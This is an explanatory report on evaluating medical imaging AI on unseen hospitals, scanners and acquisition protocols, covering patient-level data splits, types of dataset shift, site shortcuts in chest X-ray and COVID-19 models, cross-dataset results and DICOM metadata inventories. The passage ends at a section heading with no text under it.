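# Testing medical imaging AI on unseen hospitals, scanners and acquisition protocols

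## What it means to test an imaging model on unseen data

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, an MRI scan or a digitised tissue slide, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of a disease or the outline of a tumour. Most current models are neural networks, which learn to make these predictions from large numbers of labelled examples. Developers then test the model on unseen data, meaning images that played no part in training. The value of the result depends on how much these images differ from the training images. New patients at the same hospital are an easier test than patients at a distant hospital with another manufacturer's machines, so a model can perform well on the first group and poorly on the second.

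### From patient to prediction

Suppose developers at Hospital A have built a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The kind of patient likely to come to the emergency department with a cough depends on the hospital. Hospital A may serve an elderly city population, while another hospital treats mostly children, or mostly severe cases referred by smaller clinics. Each hospital, clinic or laboratory that contributes images is a *site*.

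In this report, a *scanner* is an imaging device of a particular manufacturer, model and software version, and the term includes X-ray units and pathology slide scanners. The *acquisition protocol* is the settings and procedure used to take the image. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, list what can vary: the energy and dose of the radiation and the angle of the beam in X-ray imaging, and slice thickness, pixel size and dose in CT. MRI has more such settings, including echo time, repetition time and flip angle, and each alters the contrast between tissues. Manufacturers also process the raw signal with proprietary software. According to *RadEdit* (2023), differences in acquisition also include patient positioning and the markings on the image. In pathology, the tissue stain affects the image much as these settings do.

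The hospital then stores the image as a file, perhaps cropped or compressed, with a header that may record the scanner and settings. Someone has to supply the correct answer, called the *label*. It might come from the radiologist's report at Hospital A and from a laboratory test at another hospital. Labels can differ even between two hospitals that both rely on radiologists, because one uses senior staff and the other trainees, or because they use different grading scales. Finally, the model turns the image into a score between 0 and 1.

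### Turning scores into results

The hospital converts the score to a yes or no by picking an *operating threshold* and treating every case above it as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients the model classifies as positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it classifies as negative. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model classifies 85 of them as positive along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients, its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

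AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold produces more false alarms.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a large group a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30% of them have it. For models that draw outlines, the usual measure is the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

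### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled images into training, validation and test sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes the standard definitions of these sets from a 1996 textbook by Ripley. The training set is for fitting the model's parameters. The validation set is for tuning, such as choosing the size of the network. The test set is only for assessing the finished model.

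The word "validation" can be confusing here because in medicine it usually means the final test. Walston and colleagues point to a well-known 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease that used "validation set" for what an engineer would call the test set. The reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word and prefers "internal testing" for a held-out part of the development data and "external testing" for a completely separate dataset, such as one from another institution. Many papers still call external testing *external validation*.

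When data are scarce, developers often use *cross-validation*. They split the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. This is often a form of internal testing.

One patient often supplies many images, and under any of these schemes, if some land in training and others in the test set, the test patients are not new. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of this overlap using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 recorded patients, covering three types of brain tumour. They trained four networks with each patient confined to a single fold, and again with slices assigned to folds individually, keeping the folds the same size and the same mix of tumours. Assigning slices individually put 224 of the 233 patients in more than one fold.

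Balanced accuracy, the share of each tumour type that the model classifies correctly, averaged across types, was 0.032 to 0.046 higher when the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. For ResNet50, a common network, it rose from 0.939 to 0.982, which removes about 70% of the apparent errors. Calibration also looked better, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrinking from 0.032 to 0.003. Li and Oluwadare could not separate the effect of a patient's anatomy from that of the scan settings, which slices from one patient also tend to share, but splitting the data by patient is the remedy in either case.

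Deleting duplicate images is no substitute for splitting the data by patient. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a popular collection that includes many of the same slices. They removed every test image that had a near-duplicate in the training set, and accuracy barely changed. Yet of the test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also appeared in the training set. Two neighbouring slices through one tumour are different images, so a duplicate detector keeps both.

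Many studies still do not split their data by patient. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography*, which covers a technique for imaging coronary arteries from the inside, found that only 16 of 39 papers did. In pathology, where software cuts each slide into many small tiles, the error from not doing so can be much larger than in the brain MRI example. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites work by Bussola and colleagues in which having tiles from the same patient on both sides of the split inflated results by up to 41 percentage points. The same paper describes the problem as one of nested data, with tiles within slides, slides within patients, and patients within institutions.

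### Three degrees of "new"

Testing on unseen hospitals begins with that last layer. The developers at Hospital A can test their pneumonia model on three groups of people whose images were not used to develop it.

An *in-distribution test* uses new patients from Hospital A. Their X-rays come from the same machines at the same settings as the training X-rays, and the same radiologists label them. A good result means the model has learned patterns that apply beyond the patients in its training set, though those patterns may hold only at Hospital A.

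Hospital B has the same X-ray unit, software version and protocol, but different patients. Pneumonia may be more or less common there, and the people who write the reports may have different habits. The images should look much the same, although radiographers may position patients differently.

**Patients at Hospital C.** The images come from another manufacturer's machine and are taken under a different protocol, and anything that could differ at Hospital B can differ here too.

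The tests at B and C are both *out-of-distribution tests*, because each uses data from a site, scanner or protocol absent from training. Both also count as external validation, so a reader can't tell from the words "externally validated" whether the scanners were new to the model. If the AUROC is 0.92 at A, 0.90 at B and 0.81 at C, the lower result at C could be due to its equipment, but it could also be due to differences between C's patients and B's. The three numbers alone are not enough to determine the cause.

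Equipment can also change while the hospital stays the same. The Duke University breast MRI collection that Guo and colleagues used contains images from both GE and Siemens scanners, with different typical settings for each make. This allows a cleaner comparison of scanners than using two hospitals would. In most comparisons between real datasets, more factors change at once. In the skin-disease task of *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the training images came from clinics in the United States and the out-of-distribution images from Australia and New Zealand, so the technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season all changed together.

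A study can combine several of these tests. *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy* used five-fold cross-validation, split by patient, on 230 patients from two centres. The study also held out 70 patients from a third centre and tested on them once, after the final model was chosen. The cross-validation estimates performance on new patients at the first two centres, and only the test on the 70 held-out patients gives evidence about performance at a new centre.

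### What can shift between two hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a more precise way to describe how test data differ from training data. It uses X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of Z. P(X|Z) is the probability of getting image X from anatomy Z. A *shift* is a difference in one such probability between the training data and the test data.

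- **Acquisition shift** is a change in P(X|Z). The same chest would yield a different picture, because the scanner or protocol differs.
- **Prevalence shift** is a change in P(Y). Pneumonia is more or less common, while P(X|Y), the way that pneumonia and healthy cases look, stays fixed.
- **Population shift** is a change in P(Z). The patients differ in age, sex, genetics or habits, and so in anatomy.
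- **Disease-spectrum shift**, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift, is a change in P(Z|Y). The diagnosis is the same but the disease takes another form in the body, as when a referral hospital sees more advanced pneumonia.
- **Labelling shift**, or annotation shift in their terms, is a change in P(Y|X). Two hospitals would give the same image different labels.

Which of these shifts can arise depends partly on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To tell, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the label, and the shifts to look for are population and labelling shift. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease causes the image's appearance, and the shifts to look for are then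 prevalence and disease-spectrum shift. Acquisition shift can occur in either case. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have relied on a blood test as well as the image.

Prevalence shift changes the correct probability of disease for a given image. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing an image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. Suppose 10% of patients at Hospital A have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, and the model correctly gives a certain image a probability of 50%, or even odds. The evidence in the image has then multiplied the odds by nine. At a hospital where only 2% have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%, but the model still outputs 50%. Its ranking of patients, and therefore its AUROC, is as good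 as before, but its calibration is wrong and its threshold may no longer be suitable. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) identifies recalibration, the decision rule and the assessment of performance as the stages where prevalence shift needs particular care.

A model's probabilities can easily be adjusted to a new prevalence, but this works only if prevalence is all that changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same adjustment can badly degrade calibration when the cause is a change in the images. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike will not correct for a change in prevalence. The two causes are easy to confuse because a new scanner can alter the spread of a model's scores in much the same way as a change in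 prevalence.

Sources differ on whether the machine-learning term *covariate shift* covers changes in equipment. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) unchanged, and lists differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations as common causes. Castro and colleagues use the term only for population shift and treat acquisition separately. Their usage seems safer for equipment, because a new scanner can also change P(Y|X). If a new detector renders healthy lung slightly whiter, a patch of grey that indicated early pneumonia at Hospital A may be normal at Hospital C.

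Labels need checking as much as scanners do, because an apparent scanner problem can turn out to be a disagreement between the people who labelled the images. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using data from four centres and seven annotators. It divided each loss of performance among its causes using Shapley values, which average what each cause contributes over every order in which the causes could be introduced. When models were tested across annotators, the change in annotation accounted for a loss of 7.4 points of Dice, on a scale of 100. When they were tested across centres, acquisition accounted for a loss of 6.5 points. Both figures are rough, since the spread around each (8.9 and 9.1 points) was larger than the figure itself.

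### Evaluation and detection

Out-of-distribution *evaluation* measures how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, as when a pneumonia model is tested at Hospital C. Out-of-distribution *detection* is a related field concerned with whether software can flag an unfamiliar image, so that a person can review it or the system can withhold its prediction.

Testing whether a diagnostic model works on unseen data is easy to confuse with testing whether a detector can recognise that data as unfamiliar, because the two tests share datasets and even metrics. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) held back all the brain scans of one MRI type from a particular Siemens scanner, as someone evaluating a diagnostic model might, but they did it to see whether detection methods could tell those scans from the rest. An AUROC of 0.9 in this test means that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar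 scan as stranger than a random familiar one 90% of the time. It does not measure whether the diagnosis was right, and Gutbrod and colleagues argue for analysing detection and diagnosis independently.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many real uses may be better served by a model that copes with mild changes in the data than by one that only flags them. Gutbrod and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that medical training data are often too limited to train such a model, and that flagging changes may then be more useful. However, detection methods also have weaknesses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods and found that most were worse at detecting marks whose colour differed from that of the area relevant to the diagnosis. On photographs of reddish skin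 lesions, one established method was much better at detecting red ink than black.

Detecting a new scanner may not require an image detector. Anthony and colleagues note that metadata can reveal a change of device or site, but not stray ink. Measuring how often the model is right on the new scanner's images requires labelled cases from that scanner.

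## How a test that mixes hospitals hides failure

Developers who have images from several hospitals often pool them, shuffle the patients and set some aside as the test set. Even if no patient appears in both the training and test sets, every hospital contributes to both. With this *mixed split*, a model can score highly by learning to recognise hospitals rather than disease.

### How the shortcut works

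A pool of chest X-rays might come from two hospitals, with pneumonia common at one and rare at the other. The difference in rates may come from the patients or the labelling.

The hospitals also use different equipment, image processing and markings. These leave a *site signature* on each image, meaning features that reveal where it was made and have nothing to do with disease. Pathology slides have site signatures too.

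Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training images, using whatever cues are available. An X-ray from the hospital with more pneumonia is more likely to show pneumonia, so the network can reduce its errors by raising the pneumonia score of every image with that hospital's signature. The signature may be much easier to detect than faint shadowing in a lung. Such a cue is called a *shortcut* because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

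The test images come from the same two hospitals, with the same signatures and disease rates, so the shortcut works on them too. At a third hospital, the signature is different and the link with pneumonia is gone, so the model's accuracy falls, a weakness that was not visible in the original test results.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients from Hospital A, 300 of them diseased, and 1,000 from Hospital B, 50 of them diseased. The model outputs 1 for every image from A and 0 for every image from B, regardless of whether the patient is diseased.

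AUROC compares every diseased patient's score with every healthy patient's score, which gives 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the diseased patient has the higher score, as a half if the scores tie, and as 0 otherwise.

| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 950 = 285,000 | 1 | 285,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | ½ | 105,000 |
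| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
| B | A | 50 × 700 = 35,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **577,500** | | **413,750** |

The pooled AUROC is 413,750 / 577,500, or about 0.72. Within Hospital A, every patient has the same score, so all 210,000 pairs tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The AUROC within Hospital B is also 0.5, for the same reason.

The AUROC of a yes-or-no output is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which allows a quicker check. Calling everyone at A positive and everyone else negative gives a sensitivity of 85.7% (300 of 350 diseased patients) and a specificity of 57.6% (950 of 1,650 healthy patients), and the average is again about 0.72.

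The size of the effect depends on the gap in disease rates. A model that used only hospital identity would have a pooled AUROC of 0.5 if both hospitals had the same rate, and 1 if every diseased patient came from A and every healthy one from B. Real models usually combine the hospital signature with some signs of disease, and a single pooled AUROC doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

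The best-known demonstration comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's network. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, with separate patients for training and testing at both hospitals. They kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

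| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with data from NIH and Mount Sinai would normally train on both, test on both and publish the pooled AUROC of 0.931. The same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, about the same as the models trained at one hospital scored. Most of its apparent advantage came from ranking Mount Sinai patients as more likely to have pneumonia than NIH patients. When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

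Pooling test data from two hospitals can inflate a model's result even if the model wasn't trained on data from both. The Mount Sinai model reached 0.862 on the pooled test set, higher than at either hospital alone, presumably because it tended to give Mount Sinai images higher scores.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues varied the disease rates directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while dividing the cases differently between the two. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the trained model scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing those rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The pooled score therefore improved as the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, while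 the Indiana score was lower than with balanced data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the pooled and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that radiographers place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden which hospital the image came from. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

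The study has limits as evidence about hospitals in general. Much of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came from its mix of patients, most of whom were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software also counted pneumonia when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility. Performance fell significantly from internal to external tests in three of five comparisons. In the other two, the single-hospital models did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where they were trained, within the wide margin of error.

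### COVID-19 and datasets with one source per label

Some COVID-19 datasets were close to the extreme case in the two-hospital example, where all the diseased patients come from one place and all the healthy ones from another. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), for instance, examined the problem using 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonias taken before COVID-19 existed. With data like these, anything that reveals an image's date or origin also reveals its label.

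DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether published COVID-19 detectors had learned shortcuts. Research groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a model representative of dozens of studies, made small changes to it to produce hundreds of versions, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. Their performance dropped on new datasets.

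To find the cause, the team mapped the image areas that most influenced the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Swapping the written text between a COVID-19 image and a negative one changed the models' performance. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, also lists patient positioning among the cues the models used. Changing the data made a large difference, but changing the network's architecture did not.

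*Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) used scans of 337 patients from a Texas medical centre and datasets from China, Iran and Russia. Its models identified COVID-19 when the test scans came from the same dataset as the training scans, but their AUROC fell close to 0.5 on a different dataset. Training on several datasets improved the results.

The problem is avoidable. DeGrave and colleagues recommended that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that a model could infer less about the label from the institution. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested whether sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in four COVID-19 X-ray collections. Each could in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in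 the other three, which medical professionals had curated and two of which drew on several institutions.

### Shortcuts inside one hospital

A model can also exploit differences between departments within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the images by hand.

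*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) cites a hip-fracture model by Badgeley and colleagues that did no better than chance once the analysis controlled for factors such as scanner type and make. It also cites models for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) whose high scores came partly from patients already being treated with a chest drain.

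Wang and colleagues ran their own experiment on patients at one Boston hospital who had been admitted before. From earlier discharge summaries, they estimated how likely each patient was to have a given finding before the X-ray was taken. They then paired patients who had the finding with patients who did not but had the same estimated risk. The X-ray model performed substantially worse on these pairs than on the full test set. The model may have been estimating a patient's general risk from the image, though Wang and colleagues note that high-risk patients with and without a disease may simply be harder to tell apart.

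Testing at a new hospital may not expose this kind of shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains and use portable machines for their sickest patients, so a model that relies on drains may do well at the next hospital too. It would still be little help to an emergency doctor whose patient has no drain yet.

### Seven networks and four public datasets

Many later studies have compared internal and external results. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) made one of the most complete sets of comparisons in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They used four large public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, and PadChest from Spain. They trained seven common networks on each collection to identify five conditions and normal images, then tested every network on all four. They kept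 patients separate and used only one X-ray view, since the view is a known source of differences between datasets.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the seven networks. The diagonal holds the internal results.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
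| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

Across all pairings, AUROC averaged 0.88 internally and 0.63 externally. Rafferty and Rajan also report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, where precision is the share of positive calls that are correct. AUPRC averaged 0.65 internally and 0.28 externally. Random scores would give about 0.17, so many external results were no better than guessing. F1, which combines precision and sensitivity at a chosen threshold, was between 0.60 and 0.88 internally and mostly between 0.23 and 0.40 externally.

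They also trained a network to identify an image's source from its pixels. It was right for at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. This confirms that the collections have strong site signatures, but it doesn't explain the falls in the table. Each diagnostic model trained on a single collection, and a signature shared by every training image can't help a model distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. More likely causes are shortcuts within each collection, differences in how the images look, and differences in patients and labels.

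Faulty labels may explain much of the drop in performance between hospitals. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with the dataset's label for only 49% to 59% of them. Most of the errors seem to have arisen when software converted the written reports into labels, for example by missing the "no" in "no pneumonia". But MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same labelling software, and models trained on MIMIC-CXR still scored only 0.52 on CheXpert. That drop is far steeper than any Zech and colleagues found between two hospitals, and the test is worth repeating before anyone treats the result as typical.

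Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network. The averages support this, but results within a pair varied widely. Of the networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, one scored 0.88 and another 0.54. Each network had only one training run, so the difference could be due to network design or to chance. Some of the averages also depend on very few cases. PadChest had only 48 X-rays showing pneumothorax, and the roughly five in the test set determined one-sixth of the score.

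### What AUROC can hide

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital has to act on a threshold. Rafferty and Rajan chose each model's thresholds on its own collection and then applied them unchanged elsewhere. When the ResNet101 network moved from ChestX-ray14 to PadChest, its AUROC fell only from 0.913 to 0.895. At the fixed thresholds, however, its average specificity fell from 84% to 9%, while its sensitivity rose from 79% to 99%. The model still ranked PadChest's Spanish patients well, but it would have raised an alarm for nearly all of them because their scores were above the threshold.

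A hospital can often fix this kind of failure by using its own labelled cases to choose a new threshold. No threshold could fix the models that scored 0.52 on CheXpert, because they ranked cases almost at random. Readers can tell the two failures apart if a report gives AUROC along with sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold.

Even with a new threshold, a model may be much less useful than one would expect from its AUROC. Zech and colleagues set a new threshold at each test site to catch at least 95% of pneumonias, as a screening programme might. The model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant, but its specificity at these thresholds fell from 43% to 9%. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, so reaching 95% sensitivity meant missing no more than one, and the threshold there depended on one or two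 unusual images.

### What the systematic reviews found

The typical drop in the published literature is much smaller than Rafferty and Rajan's. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, covered 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Only 77 had tested a model at an outside institution and reported results that allowed a direct comparison. Performance in those studies fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% drop, and 60 of them had a drop of 10% or less.

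Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, looked at 86 diagnostic algorithms published up to April 2021. Performance was lower on external data for 70 of them (81%). The drop was at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). They looked for study features associated with the size of the drop and found none.

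Both reviews probably understate the problem. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias, since researchers whose model fails at a second hospital may never publish the result. Developers can also choose an easy external dataset. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better externally, because the cause may be leaked data or an unrepresentative test set. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson quotes an example from Yu and colleagues' review, a public breast ultrasound dataset of very straightforward cases. Rafferty and Rajan, by contrast, reported the results for every pairing of their four datasets, good or bad. But they trained each model on a single collection with unreliable labels, which a company preparing a product would try to avoid.

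*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a more recent review by Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), found only six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that met its criteria. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. The review also reports larger losses in specificity, of up to 24 percentage points, but that figure comes from a single study of a model that detects neck fractures on CT. In a group of older trauma patients, the model's sensitivity hardly changed (85% to 86%), while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The study compared 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. If the model correctly cleared 35 of the 50 without fractures, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Among the three other studies that reported specificity on both internal and external data, it rose slightly in two and fell by one percentage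 point in the third.

### Where performance held

Several models in that review lost little performance on external data. A commercial system for finding prostate cancer on MRI had an AUROC of 0.95 internally and 0.91 externally, and its sensitivity and specificity each changed by one percentage point. A model that classifies bone metastases on CT fell from 92.3% to 91.1% accuracy. A chest CT model that separates COVID-19, influenza and normal scans fell from an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.90.

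Suleman and colleagues note that the prostate and bone studies both used data from several centres. They also suggest that the MRI models may have been steadier because their labels came from biopsies, which would make the labels more consistent between hospitals. Both explanations fit the X-ray evidence, where mislabelled images were common and a model trained on balanced data from two hospitals did equally well at a third. But six studies are too few to establish either explanation, and Yu and colleagues found no such pattern in a much larger group of studies.

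If disease rates differ between centres, as at NIH and Mount Sinai, a model trained on their combined data can also improve its internal results by recognising which centre an image came from. In the bone and prostate studies the external results held up, so any such shortcut can't have contributed much to the internal results.

A larger prostate MRI study appeared in October 2026. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that an international team trained a system called PI-CAI-2B on 18,471 scans and tested it on three outside groups. AUROC was 0.86 for 476 patients with suspected cancer, and 0.84 and 0.89 in two screening groups of 390 and 1,108 men. Hall gives no internal figure for comparison, but the three external results are close despite the different settings.

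At a fixed threshold, results differed much more between the two screening groups. In the group of 390, the system led to over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies than radiologists working without AI and found a similar number of significant cancers. In the group of 1,108, it found over 26% more high-grade cancers but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies, even though this group had the highest AUROC.

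## Stating the claim and recording where each image came from

PI-CAI-2B ranked men well by their risk of cancer in both screening groups, but it reduced unnecessary biopsies in only one. Whether it passed its external tests therefore depends on what they were meant to show. For this reason, a test starts with a written claim that is precise enough for a reader to decide which scans belong in the test.

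### From the claim to the test

If developers want to show that their model "detects lung nodules on non-contrast chest CT at hospitals not in the training data, on any scanner from four named manufacturers", each phrase in that claim determines part of the test.

| Phrase | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| "detects lung nodules" | Scans with and without nodules, all labelled under one definition, such as a minimum size |
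| "on non-contrast chest CT" | Only scans without contrast dye, at the range of doses, slice thicknesses and kernels in ordinary use (a *kernel* is the filter that makes a CT image sharper or smoother) |
| "at hospitals not in the training data" | Hospitals whose images played no part in training or tuning |
| "on any scanner from four named manufacturers" | Scans from all four manufacturers at those unseen hospitals, including some scanner models absent from training |

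The last phrase is the most demanding because "any scanner" includes models and software versions that the developers have never seen. The four manufacturers are named in the claim, so images from their scanners can appear in the training data. To support a broader claim about any manufacturer, the developers would have to leave at least one manufacturer out of training, and the result would still be evidence only about the ones they left out.

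To separate the effect of a manufacturer from the effect of a hospital, the test should include scanners from each manufacturer at two or more unseen hospitals. Four manufacturers require at least eight pairings of manufacturer and hospital. Two hospitals could supply all eight if each had scanners from all four manufacturers, but the test would need eight hospitals if each had scanners from only one.

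A narrower claim needs a smaller test. A claim about a single manufacturer would need only two pairings. If the claim covers only Hospital A and its two current scanners, testing on new patients from Hospital A is enough, but the claim no longer applies once the hospital replaces a scanner.

A test set can also be narrower than the claim without anyone noticing. In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) built a 100-patient dataset from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans, by choosing the scans with the thinnest slices. A good result on those patients would support a claim about thin-slice chest CT, but not about chest CT in general.

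### The inventory

The second step is to make an inventory, a table with one row per scan that records where and how the hospital made the scan. Most of this information comes from the file header. Radiology images use a format called DICOM, whose header has separate fields for the patient, the equipment and the settings.

| Images | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| All types | Institution, manufacturer, model, serial number, software version, date |
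| CT | Tube voltage, tube current, kernel, slice thickness, reconstruction diameter, contrast agent |
| MRI | Field strength, sequence, echo time, repetition time, inversion time, flip angle, slice thickness |
| X-ray | View (frontal or lateral, and the direction of the beam), body part, left or right, detector, portable or fixed unit |
| Mammography | View, left or right breast, detector, 2D or tomosynthesis, raw or processed image |
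| Pathology slides | Laboratory that prepared the slide, stain, section thickness, slide scanner, pixel size, compression |

CT settings can change an image as much as MRI settings do. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, notes that dose and kernel alter noise and how edges look. Pathology slides often come in the scanner manufacturer's own file format, and stain details may exist only in the laboratory's records.

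The DICOM standard, published by the trade association NEMA, allows many of these fields to be empty or missing. *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), the part that defines the header, requires the manufacturer field but allows it to be blank. Institution, model, serial number, software version and MRI field strength are all optional. The serial number may also identify only part of the equipment. On some X-ray systems, it belongs to the plate reader, which several rooms can share, rather than the X-ray unit.

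Metadata values need cleaning before anyone counts them. The sample MRI records in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) spell one GE model as both "Signa.HDxt" and "Signa_HDxt", which a program would count as two models. They also give repetition time in seconds, whereas NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) defines it in milliseconds. CT manufacturers name reconstruction kernels differently, so it helps to sort them into broad groups, such as those for brain, soft tissue, lung and bone in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026).

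### Missing and wrong entries

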